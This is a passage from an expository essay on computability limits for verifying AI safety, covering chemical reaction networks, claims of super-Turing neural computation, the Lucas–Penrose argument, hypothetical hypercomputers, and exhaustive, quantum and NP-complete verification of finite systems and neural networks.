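Reachability becomes undecidable in networks where the presence of one species can block a reaction, which Bajaj, Santos and colleagues (2026) study in *Reachability with Restricted Reactions in Inhibitory Chemical Reaction Networks*. Such a network can test whether a species has run out, so it can run any program without error. However, reachability remains decidable if the species have a fixed order and each reaction requires the absence of the first k of them, for some k. Living cells use repressor proteins to block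 genes, although this blocking is rarely perfect.

### What is likely to happen

A register machine is a simple computer that can do everything a Turing machine can. It has a few registers, each holding a whole number, and its instructions either add 1 to a register or subtract 1, with a jump elsewhere if the register is already at zero. Soloveichik, Cook and colleagues (2008), in *Computation with Finite Stochastic Chemical Reaction Networks*, translate these instructions into reactions. A single molecule Sᵢ marks instruction i as the current one, and the number of R molecules is the value of a register:

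- "Add 1 and go to instruction j" becomes Sᵢ → Sⱼ + R.
- "Subtract 1 and go to j, or go to k if the register is at zero" becomes two reactions, Sᵢ + R → Sⱼ and Sᵢ → Sₖ.

The reaction Sᵢ → Sₖ can occur by mistake while R molecules remain. Slowing the reaction makes this error unlikely but not impossible. With a fixed error rate of 1/1000 per step, a computation of a million steps would almost certainly fail. Soloveichik and colleagues therefore make the reaction increasingly rare as the computation proceeds. For example, if the chance of an error at step t is 0.001/t², the total chance of an error over an endless computation is below 0.002.

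A network can therefore compute anything a Turing machine can, only polynomially slower, with a nonzero chance of error that can be made as small as desired. Cook and colleagues report that universal computation with a fixed limit on error would be impossible if each reaction's probability depended only on which reactions were possible, and not on the number of molecules.

Universal computation is also impossible if no error is allowed. Suppose a network must signal its final answer by producing a Y molecule for "yes" or an N molecule for "no". Suppose also that the correct answer is "no" for five input molecules and "yes" for eight. The reactions that produce N from five molecules can also occur when there are eight, with three left over, so the network has some chance of wrongly producing N. Cummings and colleagues conclude that a network that must signal a final answer and never err can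 give only one answer, whatever its input.

A reaction network can simulate any Turing machine with a total chance of error below 1%, and it can be designed to release a toxin when the simulation halts. The toxin then appears with probability above 99% if the machine halts and below 1% if it does not. So no algorithm can decide, for every network, whether a toxin is likely to appear, although an algorithm can decide whether it is possible.

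A developer could require that producing the toxin be impossible. Karp and Miller's algorithm would then give a correct verdict on every network, but it would reject networks that are safe in practice, such as one with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of producing the toxin.

The same contrast applies to whether a network ever stops, meaning that no further reaction can occur. Gianluigi Zavattaro and Luca Cardelli proved in *Termination Problems in Chemical Kinetics* (2008) that an algorithm can decide whether a network might stop. No algorithm can decide whether it stops with probability 1, or with at least some given probability above zero. For example, if we remove ∅ → Y from the three-reaction network and start with one Y, the network might stop, but does so only half the time. Zavattaro (2009) writes in *On the Computational Strength of Calculi for (Bio)Chemistry* that chemistry is not Turing-universal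 but can approximate universal models to any degree of precision.

In practice, counting molecules is a very inefficient way to store information. A register that holds a 79-bit number may need about 6 × 10²³ molecules, or 18 grams of water, and every further bit doubles the amount. A container of fixed size therefore has little memory for each species, and questions about its behaviour are decidable in principle. Long molecules such as DNA store information much more compactly. Charles Bennett sketched hypothetical enzymes that would run a Turing machine by modifying such a molecule, which serves as the tape.

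### Answers that settle only in the limit

What a reaction network can compute also depends on when its answer counts as final. Cummings and colleagues compare three rules. Under the "committing" rule, the first Y or N molecule settles the answer. Under the "stable" rule, the answer counts once no sequence of reactions could change it. Under the "limit-stable" rule, the answer must stop changing at some point with probability 1, even if a change always remains possible.

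| Rule | What a network can decide without error | What it can decide with a small chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Committing | Nothing, since its answer is always the same | Everything a Turing machine can decide |
| Stable | Simple arithmetic conditions, such as "the number is even" | Everything a Turing machine can decide |
| Limit-stable | Everything a Turing machine with a halting oracle can decide | The same |

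In the three-reaction example, let the presence of Y mean "yes". This answer is never stable, because every Y could still disappear. But whenever the solution is empty, a new Y arrives, and its descendants have a good chance of never dying out. So with probability 1, the solution is empty only finitely many times, and the answer "yes" is limit-stable.

To decide whether a Turing machine M halts, a network can start with the answer "no" and simulate M repeatedly from the beginning, for more steps each time. After each simulation, it answers "yes" if M halted and "no" if M did not. Some simulations will contain errors, but Cummings and colleagues make the chance of error shrink so fast from one simulation to the next that the chances add up to a finite number. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many errors then occur, with probability 1. Once the errors have stopped and the simulations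 are long enough for M to halt if it ever does, the answer remains correct forever.

An ordinary Turing machine that may change its answer any finite number of times can decide exactly the same questions, so none of this power comes from chemistry.

It also gives a developer no better verifier. Suppose the usual search for violations displays "safe" until it finds one and "unsafe" from then on. The display is correct in the limit for every program, but nobody can tell in general when "safe" is final. If a program could calculate, for every case, a time after which the display would no longer change, it could run the search for that long and decide whether any given program is safe, which is impossible. Some requirements, including "eventually answers every input", cannot be decided even in the limit, because a halting oracle is not enough to decide them.

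### Neurons as computers

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of idealised neurons that are either on or off. These networks are equivalent to finite automata, as *An Attractor-Based Complexity Measurement for Boolean Recurrent Neural Networks* recounts, so reachability is decidable for them. Siegelmann and Sontag's networks match Turing machines because their units can take any value between 0 and 1.

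Synapses, the connections between neurons, change in strength as an animal learns. In *Turing complete neural computation based on synaptic plasticity*, Cabessa (2019) showed that such changes could supply the memory for universal computation even if most of the neurons are only on or off. In the model, a synapse stores a whole number k as the strength 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. If the neuron before the synapse fires one step earlier than the neuron after it, the strength moves halfway to 1, which adds 1 to k. Firing in the opposite order subtracts 1. Two such counters and a finite set of instructions can simulate any Turing machine.

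The model simplifies a biological rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. As a claim about brains, it has the same weakness as other analog models, because the synaptic strengths that represent large numbers are almost identical. With errors of about a thousandth, a synapse could store only about ten different numbers, but simulating a Turing machine with two counters requires enormous numbers.

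As with other noisy hardware, undecidability would return if a neural substrate could keep adding reliable memory.

### Claims that plasticity or interaction adds power

In 2011 Jérémie Cabessa and Hava Siegelmann proved that a neural network whose weights change over time can compute more than a Turing machine can, even if the weights are always rational numbers. They suggested that these changes might be crucial to what neural networks can compute.

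The extra power comes from the sequence of weights. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) points out that the changes in the weights are supplied from outside as an advice string, rather than computed by the network or learned from its environment. They add power only if no Turing machine could compute them. A single weight that switches between two values is enough if the sequence of its values lists the answers to the halting problem. The digits of a fixed real weight can list the same answers.

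A Turing machine can simulate any network whose weights change according to a computable rule. Cabessa's model of synaptic plasticity has such a rule and is equivalent to a Turing machine, so learning by itself adds no computational power.

*Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) names interaction, evolution and infinity as the three sources of super-Turing power, and states that evolutionary automata can accept every language over a given alphabet. There are more languages than finite texts, so most languages have no finite description. An automaton that accepts one of these languages must therefore contain an infinite amount of information that someone or something has supplied.

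In Turing's definition, a machine receives its whole input at the start, whereas an animal or a robot acts, observes the result and acts again. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* concludes that interaction can accomplish things that computation alone cannot. But a Turing machine can also receive new input between steps. Each of its responses is then a computable function of everything it has received so far, so its sequence of responses can be uncomputable only if the sequence of inputs from its environment is uncomputable.

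Safety properties also remain in coRE for a program that interacts, because any violation shows up in a finite record of the exchange.

*Symbolic Modeling of Asynchronous Neural Dynamics Reveals Potential Synchronous Roots* presents a model with concurrent threads and a learning rule. It suggests that these two features intuitively make the model super-Turing, though proving this would take substantial work. However, threads and learning rules are ordinary software, which a Turing machine can simulate given the same inputs.

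Engineers also use "super-Turing" in a looser sense, to describe circuits that learn while they operate. *HfZrO-based synaptic resistor circuit for a Super-Turing intelligent system* (2025) describes a circuit that learned to steer a drone around obstacles in a simulated environment without prior training. *Super-Turing synaptic resistor circuits for intelligent morphing wing* (2025) uses the term in the same way. Such circuits may well be faster and use less power than a conventional chip, but a digital program can also update its own weights while it runs.

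### Engineered cells

Biologists can program living cells, but only with very small programs. Goñi-Moreno (2024), in *Biocomputation*, reports that a fairly large logic function in a cell takes six to eight genes, while the bacterium *Escherichia coli* has more than 4,000. Researchers have also built simple state machines, such as a genetic "toggle switch" from 2000 in which two chemical inputs switch a bacterium between two stable states. All these devices are finite, so questions about an idealised model of one are decidable.

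Goñi-Moreno calls for cellular computers that go beyond Turing's model, but acknowledges that no one has built a practical one. The article describes advantages of a different kind, such as a cell living among plants that could detect a dangerous combination of two pollutants, respond to it and reproduce. A cell's program is harder to verify than its small size suggests, because its behaviour depends on where the new genes sit in the chromosome, on the host strain and on the cell's surroundings, and because the genes mutate.

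Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*, reviews attempts to exceed Turing machines and judges that they are "either useful or realizable, but not both". Oracles and machines that calculate with exact real numbers would be useful, but nobody can build them. Machines that behave randomly can be built, but they add only random quantities. The judgement covers existing proposals and does not prove that every future one will fail. It fits the neural models, where networks need uncomputable weights to exceed Turing machines, and those that follow a computable rule do not exceed them.

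### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Kirkpatrick nevertheless believes that human mathematicians can do things no present-day computer can. This belief has a long history. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorems show that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If they are right, the brain is a physical device that does something no Turing machine can, and the physical Church–Turing thesis is false. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

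1. Suppose that some program can prove exactly the arithmetical sentences that a certain mathematician can prove. These sentences are then the theorems of a theory T whose axioms an algorithm can list.
2. The mathematician can see that T is consistent.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, T does not prove Con(T), the sentence stating that T is consistent.
4. So the mathematician can establish a sentence that the program cannot prove, which contradicts the first step.

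The main reply, which Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that the mathematician may not be able to see that T is consistent. Gödel's theorem establishes only that *if* T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T). T can prove this conditional statement too, so knowing it gives the mathematician no advantage. To gain one, the mathematician would have to know that T is consistent, where T stands for everything the mathematician can prove. People are often wrong about whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege's axioms for arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent, and so, as Kirkpatrick mentions, did a logical system that Alonzo Church proposed in 1932.

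A mathematician may feel confident that T is consistent, and may be right. But a program can also be written to assert, without proof, that its own theory is consistent. If confidence without proof counts for the mathematician, it should count for the program too.

Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that the mathematician would have to know which theory T is. A person could be equivalent to some program without being able to find out which, and the axioms of T, if written out from the workings of a brain, might be too complicated for anyone to judge.

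Penrose responded that individual mistakes do not matter, because mathematicians can correct them, and that the argument concerns what mathematicians can establish beyond doubt. He also offered a second version, in which a mathematician supposes that they are a particular program and derives a contradiction from their own soundness. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that assuming mathematicians know they are sound leads to a contradiction whether or not they are programs. Löb's theorem creates the same difficulty for an agent that tries to prove its own reasoning reliable.

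Kirkpatrick's version of the argument uses Kruskal's tree theorem, which concerns infinite collections of finite trees. Kirkpatrick states that computers cannot construct a proof of the theorem because their logic is second-order arithmetic, which is too weak. But a computer has no built-in set of axioms for mathematics. Kirkpatrick accepts that a computer can check a proof of the theorem in set theory, so a program could generate every string of symbols in order of length, check each one, and eventually find a proof. Kirkpatrick is also wrong that second-order arithmetic is too weak. The full system proves Kruskal's theorem, and only some weaker parts of it do not.

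Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that no program proves exactly what a given mathematician can prove. The mathematician might still be unable to decide, for every program, whether it halts or whether it is safe.

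## Proposals for machines beyond Turing's

Several logicians, physicists and philosophers have described devices designed to decide the halting problem. Networks with exact real weights would look up stored answers, and Kieu's quantum procedure relies on a criterion that probably fails. Other proposals use the ordinary method of running a program and waiting to see whether it halts, but rely on unusual physics to bring the wait to an end.

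### Accelerating machines

Suppose a Turing machine performs its first step in half a second, its second in a quarter of a second, and its nth in 2⁻ⁿ seconds. These times add up to one second, so the machine completes infinitely many steps in that time. Hermann Weyl discussed such a machine in 1927, and it is one of ten kinds of hypercomputer that Ord surveys.

To decide whether a program p stops on an input x, the machine writes 0 on a reserved square, simulates p on x, and changes the 0 to 1 if the simulation stops. After one second, the square contains 1 if p stops and 0 if it runs forever. The same method decides whether a program ever outputs FIRE on any input.

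It works because the machine changes the reserved square at most once. If a program instead flips a bit at every step, its rules determine the bit at every moment before the second is up, but not afterwards.

The physical difficulties begin within the first 150 steps. By step 62, light can travel less than the width of an atom in the time available, so the moving parts would have to be smaller than atoms. Step 144 would have to take less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, below which no tested theory applies. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a quantum system needs a minimum energy to change from one state to a clearly different one in a given time, and that halving the time doubles this energy. Step 144 would need about as much energy as 100 litres of petrol contain, confined to a region so small that, by the usual formula, it would collapse into a black hole.

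### A computer in orbit around a black hole

General relativity offers a way to watch a computer run forever without speeding it up. Clocks run more slowly in stronger gravity, and there is no limit to the difference. In a paper on how such a computer could send its answer to an observer, Wüthrich (2014) traces the idea to a course that István Németi taught in 1987. David Malament, Itamar Pitowsky and Mark Hogarth developed it over the next five years.

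In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, an object can travel for an infinite time by its own clock while its whole path stays in the past of a single event. An observer who reaches that event after a finite time can have received a signal from any point on the path. Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, describe how this could work near a rotating black hole, which has an inner horizon as well as an outer one:

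1. The computer enters a stable circular orbit outside the black hole and stays there forever.
2. The observer falls in, on a path that avoids the ring-shaped singularity and reaches the inner horizon after a finite time by the observer's clock.
3. The computer simulates p on x and sends a signal if p stops.
4. If the observer reaches the inner horizon without receiving a signal, p runs forever.

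The black hole must rotate or carry an electric charge. Otherwise the observer hits the singularity before the later signals can arrive.

Etesi and Németi prove that a computer of this kind can decide every semi-decidable problem. With two kinds of signal, the observer can also answer combined questions, such as whether one program halts and another does not. Hogarth later described more complicated spacetimes in which a computer could decide every sentence of arithmetic. Philip Welch went further in *The extent of computation in Malament-Hogarth spacetimes*, but also found upper limits under mild assumptions. Etesi and Németi point out that some limit is unavoidable, because there are more functions than finite descriptions of experiments.

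### Why silence is hard to interpret

The observer can check a signal by using its arrival time to calculate when the computer would have sent it, and so roughly which step the simulation would have reached. The observer then runs p for that many steps to see whether it really stops. If it does not, the signal was false, perhaps radiation from the singularity.

Silence cannot be checked in this way. It could mean that p runs forever, but also that the computer broke down, the observer missed the signal, or the observer has not yet reached the inner horizon. In a safety test where a signal would indicate harm, any of these failures would look like proof of safety.

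Wüthrich thinks the most serious obstacle, apart from communication, is locating the inner horizon. Nothing in the observer's surroundings marks this horizon, because its position depends on the structure of spacetime as a whole. John Manchak proved in 2009 that, under mild assumptions, no observations can determine that structure.

The computer could send regular reports, and the observer could take it as a sign of having crossed the horizon when they stop. But infinitely many reports would arrive in a finite time, each with a higher frequency and more energy than the last, and the observer would burn. Light from the outside universe poses the same danger unless its sources fade quickly enough.

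Even a single signal becomes shorter and higher in frequency the later the computer sends it, until no instrument could detect it. Németi and Gyula Dávid suggested sending a messenger into the black hole instead, but an observer who had heard nothing would not know whether the messenger was still on the way. They also suggested that the computer could signal by changing how much matter it feeds into the black hole, which might also stop the black hole from evaporating. This would need an endless supply of matter.

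Wüthrich proposes using pairs of entangled particles. The computer would measure its particle if p stopped, and the observer would check the other particle for an effect. Standard quantum mechanics predicts no detectable effect, whichever measurement comes first. Wüthrich argues that the proofs of this result assume too much to settle the case inside a black hole, but acknowledges that no working protocol exists.

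Stability is a further problem. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, complete information about the universe at one time does not determine everything that happens later. Roger Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture implies that this does not happen in physically realistic spacetimes. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) connects the conjecture to computation and describes a class of Malament–Hogarth spacetimes in which an infinite region of space is visible from one event. Radiation from such a region can pile up at the black hole's inner horizon, and many physicists expect that even a slight disturbance would make it destructive. Mihalis Dafermos and Jonathan Luk showed in 2017 that spacetime remains continuous up to the inner horizon if the outside of the black hole is stable, but this does not show that an observer would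 survive there.

Even if all of this could be solved, the observer would learn the answer inside the black hole and could never report it to anyone outside, including the people who wanted to know whether their AI was safe.

### Loops in time

A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that leads an object back to its own past. Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain such paths. Creating one seems to require exotic conditions such as negative energy density, and nobody knows whether it is possible.

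Suppose a computer receives a bit from its own future, flips it and sends it back in time. Neither 0 nor 1 is consistent. In 1991 David Deutsch proposed that the state of such a time loop may be probabilistic, provided only that one trip round the loop leaves the state unchanged. The bit is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, and flipping it does not change those probabilities. Reflective oracles avoid the diagonal argument in the same way.

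Under Deutsch's rule, a loop can search for harmful inputs to an AI. The loop carries n bits, which a computer gives to the AI as input. If the AI outputs FIRE, the computer sends the same input back round the loop. Otherwise it sends the next input, returning to the first after the last. If any inputs are harmful, only those can appear in a consistent state, because the computer keeps replacing every other input until it reaches a harmful one. If none are harmful, all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely. A developer can therefore read one input from the loop and run the AI on it once. If the AI does not output FIRE, no n-bit input makes it do so.

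Aaronson and John Watrous proved in 2009 that computers, whether classical or quantum, with loops in time of polynomial size can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE in polynomial time. All of these problems are decidable.

Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (2016), in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, removed the limit on size. To decide whether p halts, their loop carries a record of p's run so far, and the computer treats it as follows:

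- If the record shows p halting, the computer sends it back unchanged.
- If the record is correct but p has not yet halted, the computer tosses a coin. It either adds one more step or starts again from an empty record.
- If the record contains a mistake, the computer starts again from an empty record.

If p halts, the only consistent state is the complete record of its run, since every other record is eventually replaced. If p runs forever, the record is empty with probability 1/2, has one step with probability 1/4, two steps with probability 1/8, and so on. Reading the record once therefore reveals whether p halts.

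Aaronson and colleagues proved that such loops can decide exactly what an ordinary computer with a halting oracle can decide, and that using a quantum computer again does not extend this. The loop's memory must have no fixed limit, because a program that halts after t steps needs a record of t steps, and no algorithm can bound t in advance. If a program could calculate a limit on the average length of the record, the loop would decide only what a Turing machine can.

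When p never halts, the record has only one step on average. Aaronson and colleagues describe it as a finite certificate that p runs forever. But the first step of a program that halts after a million steps gives the same kind of record, so the certificate is useful only to someone who already trusts the loop.

There may be reason not to trust it, because Deutsch pointed out that the full physical state of the loop could be consistent without solving the problem. For example, the computer's circuit boards might have melted and would then go round the loop unchanged. Deutsch thought it natural to assume that any real loops would behave like this. Aaronson and colleagues regard whether they would as an open question about physics.

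Seth Lloyd and others proposed a different rule that keeps only the runs that return the loop to its starting state. This rule makes no new problems decidable if every run ends, but it decides the halting problem if runs may go on forever and one can discard those too. To test whether a program p halts, one can use a second program that stops at once and answers "no" with probability 1/100, and otherwise simulates p and answers "yes" if p halts. Among the runs that end, 99% answer "yes" if p halts, and all answer "no" if it does not. This method requires discarding endless runs, which nobody can recognise in general.

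### The wider debate

Ord argues that people have accepted the physical Church–Turing thesis on "such a weak basis of evidence", and that the failure to design a hypercomputer shows at most that the problem is hard. He compares this to geometry before Einstein, when most mathematicians dismissed non-Euclidean geometry as a fantasy, although it turned out to describe the universe. Jack Copeland, who introduced the word "hypercomputation" with Diane Proudfoot in 1999, stresses that the evidence for the original Church–Turing thesis concerns human clerks and does not carry over to every physical device.

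*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) likewise calls the physical thesis a conjecture, and argues that physics offers only incomplete models, mostly of idealised situations. This is a reason to be cautious about the thesis, but it is not evidence that any process physics has yet to model computes more than a Turing machine can.

Etesi and Németi distinguish what a device could compute according to one chosen theory from what it could compute given everything known about the universe. Their result is only about the first, with classical general relativity as the chosen theory. They acknowledge that by the second, stricter standard, even most functions that Turing machines compute may be impossible to compute, for example if the universe has a finite future.

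Davis objects that real-valued weights already contain the answers, but this objection does not apply to accelerating machines, orbiting computers or time loops, because their starting data can all be finite. These proposals need unlimited memory instead. An orbiting computer with s bits of memory must repeat a state within 2ˢ steps, and running it longer reveals nothing new. If a finite region can hold only finite information, as Arrighi and Dowek assume, the computer must keep expanding. Wüthrich accepts that the computer would need unlimited energy and must never crash, but regards this as compatible with known physics in principle.

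The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini also accepts that relativistic hypercomputers are possible in principle, but concludes, in a passage Wüthrich quotes, that they do not refute the physical thesis "for now and the foreseeable future". One reason is that nobody could repeat the computation, because the observer cannot come back out. Aaronson and colleagues are content for readers to treat the power of time loops as further evidence that they do not exist. That inference is only as strong as the reader's prior confidence in the physical thesis, so it cannot be used to prove the thesis.

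As Ord and Copeland point out, nobody has ruled out hypercomputation. But every proposal so far relies on a theory in conditions where nobody has tested it, and usually where other known physics suggests it fails.

### Undecidability as an argument about physics

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue from the opposite direction. They take undecidability itself as evidence that nature is not algorithmic, in four steps:

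1. A computational theory of quantum gravity would consist of a finite set of axioms, or one that an algorithm can list, with ordinary rules of inference.
2. By Gödel's theorem, some true sentences in its language would be unprovable. Tarski's theorem implies that the theory could not define its own truth, and a theorem of Gregory Chaitin places further limits on what it could prove.
3. A complete theory must therefore include a truth predicate that no algorithm can capture. They call the use of it "non-algorithmic understanding", and cite Lucas and Penrose in its support.
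4. Since any simulation is algorithmic, the universe cannot be a simulation.

If step 3 were right, the physical thesis might well be false. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that step 3 confuses proving facts about a process with carrying it out. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few simple rules. It can simulate any Turing machine, so some questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable, but a laptop can still calculate each new state from the last. To show that no computer could simulate the universe, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process whose next state depends on the answer to an undecidable question.

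They do cite physical examples, including the spectral gap problem. In a response quoted in Skeptophilia's *The incomplete algorithm* (2025), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder points out that such examples always involve an infinite limit, such as infinitely many atoms. Nobody has measured a quantity that is provably uncomputable.

The argument also misstates Chaitin's theorem, which concerns sentences stating that a particular string has high complexity. Faizal and colleagues write that any sentence above a certain complexity is undecidable in the theory. But if n is a long random number, the sentence "n = n" is as complex as n and trivial to prove.

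*Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) adds that physicists can axiomatise individual theories despite Gödel's theorem, because they can choose stronger axioms when they need to prove more. The stronger theory will have unprovable sentences of its own, so this does not fully answer Faizal and colleagues. Redden's reply does fully answer them, because a theory can leave many sentences unproved and still determine everything that happens.

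### How to recognise a hypercomputer

Suppose someone offers a developer a sealed box that is said to solve the halting problem. An ordinary computer could produce any finite list of the box's answers, because a program can store the list in a table. Deutsch concluded that no experiment could show that a device does something uncomputable.

Leshem (2018), in *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, considers a test that can revise its verdict as more bits arrive. The box outputs one bit after another, and the claim is that they match a particular uncomputable sequence, such as the answers to the halting problem. After each bit, an ordinary program accepts or rejects the claim. It may change its verdict any finite number of times, but must eventually settle on "accept" if the claim is true and "reject" if it is false. Leshem proves that no such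 test exists.

To see why, suppose that one did, and that it accepts the true sequence at every stage from the 1,000th bit onwards. For each length m above 1,000, a program could list all strings of m bits that the test accepts at every stage from 1,000 to m. The true string is always on the list. Wrong strings may be there too, but no infinite wrong sequence can stay on it forever, because the test would then have settled on accepting a false claim. By a standard result called König's lemma, the strings on the list must eventually agree on the first bit, then on the first two, and so on. The program could therefore compute the true sequence, which is impossible. (Leshem's own proof considers only whether the test accepts at the last stage, which leaves a gap. Requiring it to accept at every stage closes the gap.)

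The developer can confirm a correct answer of "halts" by running the program until it stops, though this may take longer than anyone can wait. Running the program can refute an answer of "never halts" but cannot confirm it. A safety certificate is an answer of this second type, because it is a claim that a search for harm will never succeed.

The claim that the box never wrongly answers "never halts" is therefore like a safety property, because one error would refute it but no number of correct answers would prove it. Suppose the box is really an ordinary computer that answers "never halts" whenever a program runs for more than 10³⁰ steps. No test people could carry out would expose this. The box would certify as safe an AI with a single harmful input that a search would reach only after 10³¹ steps, even if the AI caused harm within a second of someone typing that input.

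A developer can avoid trusting the box by using it to find proofs. Suppose a theory T can prove that a program never halts. The developer uses the box to find the length of the shortest proof, then the proof itself, one bit at a time, by asking questions such as "is there a proof of this length that begins with 0?". A proof a million bits long takes about a million questions, whereas an exhaustive search might have to try 2^1,000,000 strings. A simple program can then check the proof, so a faulty box could waste the developer's time but not produce a false certificate.

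This would be very useful, but it doesn't cover every safe program. For any kind of certificate that an ordinary program can check, some programs run forever without having one, because "runs forever" is not in RE. So no ordinary check of this kind can confirm the answers that no Turing machine could have supplied. Lin's game with two provers would overcome this limit, with a small chance of error, but only if the box contained provers with the more general kind of entanglement and unlimited computing power.

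The remaining option is to trust the box, as people trust many instruments, because a well-tested theory explains how it works. However, all tests of a theory have finite precision, while a hypercomputer depends on the theory's predictions for infinitely many steps or unlimited memory. Astronomers could confirm general relativity outside black holes to a hundred decimal places and still not know whether an observer at the inner horizon would receive the signal.

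### What a halting oracle would certify

A developer who had a halting oracle, and good reason to trust it, could use it to check today's AI systems, because they are ordinary programs. A language model that reads up to 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of full length. Whether any of them leads to a forbidden output is decidable without the oracle, but no ordinary computer could check them all, while the oracle could settle the question with one query.

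It would also settle the question for an agent with unlimited storage and running time, provided a program can detect harm from a finite record. If the agent makes random choices, the developer can treat the random bits as part of the input and check that no sequence of choices leads to harm. The certificate would also cover an agent that rewrites itself, as long as every later version is an ordinary program, because running the first version includes running its successors.

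The certificate would no longer apply if the agent, or any later version of it, gained access to a halting oracle. The developer would then need a verifier one level higher. Hogarth's more complicated spacetimes might make one possible. Matt Hastings has asked whether time loops that contain smaller loops would be stronger, and Aaronson and colleagues leave the question open. Without a stronger verifier, the developer could certify only some of these agents. To keep the general guarantee, the developer would have to prevent every certified AI from using a halting oracle, including any AI that could build one.

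## Finite machines, where checking is possible but costly

Today's AI systems run on devices with finite memory. In principle, an ordinary computer can check such devices without a halting oracle, which nobody has.

### A closed machine halts or repeats

A closed device receives no input after it starts. If it is deterministic and has M bits of memory, including the memory that holds its program, it has at most 2^M states. If it runs for 2^M steps without halting, it must have repeated a state and will repeat the same cycle forever. A verifier can therefore decide whether the device halts by running it for at most 2^M steps.

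The device's whole future consists of a finite beginning and perhaps a finite cycle, so the same method answers any question about which states it will visit. The method can also determine whether the device will keep sending status signals forever. No procedure can reliably confirm or refute that kind of requirement for programs with unlimited memory.

If the device receives inputs, a state can have several successors, so the verifier has to explore a finite graph instead of a single path. Engineers often write requirements for such systems in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "an answer follows every request". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* notes that checking an LTL requirement is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory.

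*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* objects that checking any finite computer takes a much bigger one, which needs a bigger one to check it, and so on endlessly. But for a closed device with M bits of memory, the verifier needs only about twice as much, with M bits to store the device's state and M to count its steps. If the device takes inputs, about M² bits are enough. The series also continues only if each verifier has to be checked by exhaustive search, and people can inspect a short verifying program directly.

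The obstacle is time, because even a small device can have too many states to check one by one. A device with 300 bits of memory has up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, the number of states has about 19 billion digits.

However, a verifier does not always have to visit the states one by one. Suppose a device with a million bits of memory stores a number that starts at 0. It adds 2 at every step and returns to 0 when it runs out of room. The number is never odd, because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and this proof is equally short however much memory the device has. Verification software uses the same idea when it describes a huge set of states with a short formula. By 1990, Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and others had used such formulas to check circuits with more than 10²⁰ states.

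### Searching every input

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. If 10⁸⁰ computers each tested 10²⁰ inputs per second for 30 billion years, they would test about 10¹¹⁸ inputs in total, a negligible fraction of those possible.

If the model always outputs its most likely next token and drops the oldest one from its window, it is also a closed machine. Its weights never change, so its state is just the 1,000 tokens in the window, which take about 15,600 bits to store. Left running, it must eventually repeat itself, though perhaps not for 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ steps.

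A quantum computer can search faster, using an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996. To search N inputs for a harmful one:

1. Prepare a state in which every input has the same amplitude, 1/√N.
2. Run the model on all the inputs in superposition, and reverse the sign of the amplitude of any harmful input.
3. Replace each amplitude by its mirror image on the other side of the average. This raises the amplitude of a harmful input by about 2/√N and slightly lowers the others.
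4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 0.8 × √N times, then measure.

If there is one harmful input, the measurement almost certainly finds it. If there are several, or an unknown number, a modified version of the search takes at most about √N rounds. If repeated searches return only harmless inputs, the model is probably safe, and further repetitions make a mistake less likely.

Taking the square root halves the exponent, so for the language model the search would need about 2 × 10²³⁴⁹ rounds instead of 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ runs, which is still impossible. Charles Bennett and others proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can do much better if it can only run the model and look at the results. An algorithm that also uses the model's internal structure might do better, whether it is quantum or classical.

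Grover's algorithm could matter for smaller systems. A controller with a 60-bit input has about 10¹⁸ possible inputs. At a million runs per second, a classical search would take about 36,000 years. A quantum search at the same speed would take about 14 minutes, although no existing quantum computer comes close to that speed.

### Neural networks with inputs of fixed size

Research on the computational complexity of exactly verifying neural networks began with networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. Verifying such a network means determining whether any input in an allowed range produces a forbidden output. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete.

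The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. In network verification, the solution is a harmful input, which anyone can check by running the network once.

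One can show that the problem is as hard as any in NP by translating 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with three variables or their negations. Solving 3-SAT means deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − (1 − z)) is then 1 if the example clause holds and 0 otherwise. A network can add up one such expression for each clause, with extra units to ensure that the inputs are 0 or 1. The total reaches the number of clauses for some input exactly when the formula has a solution.

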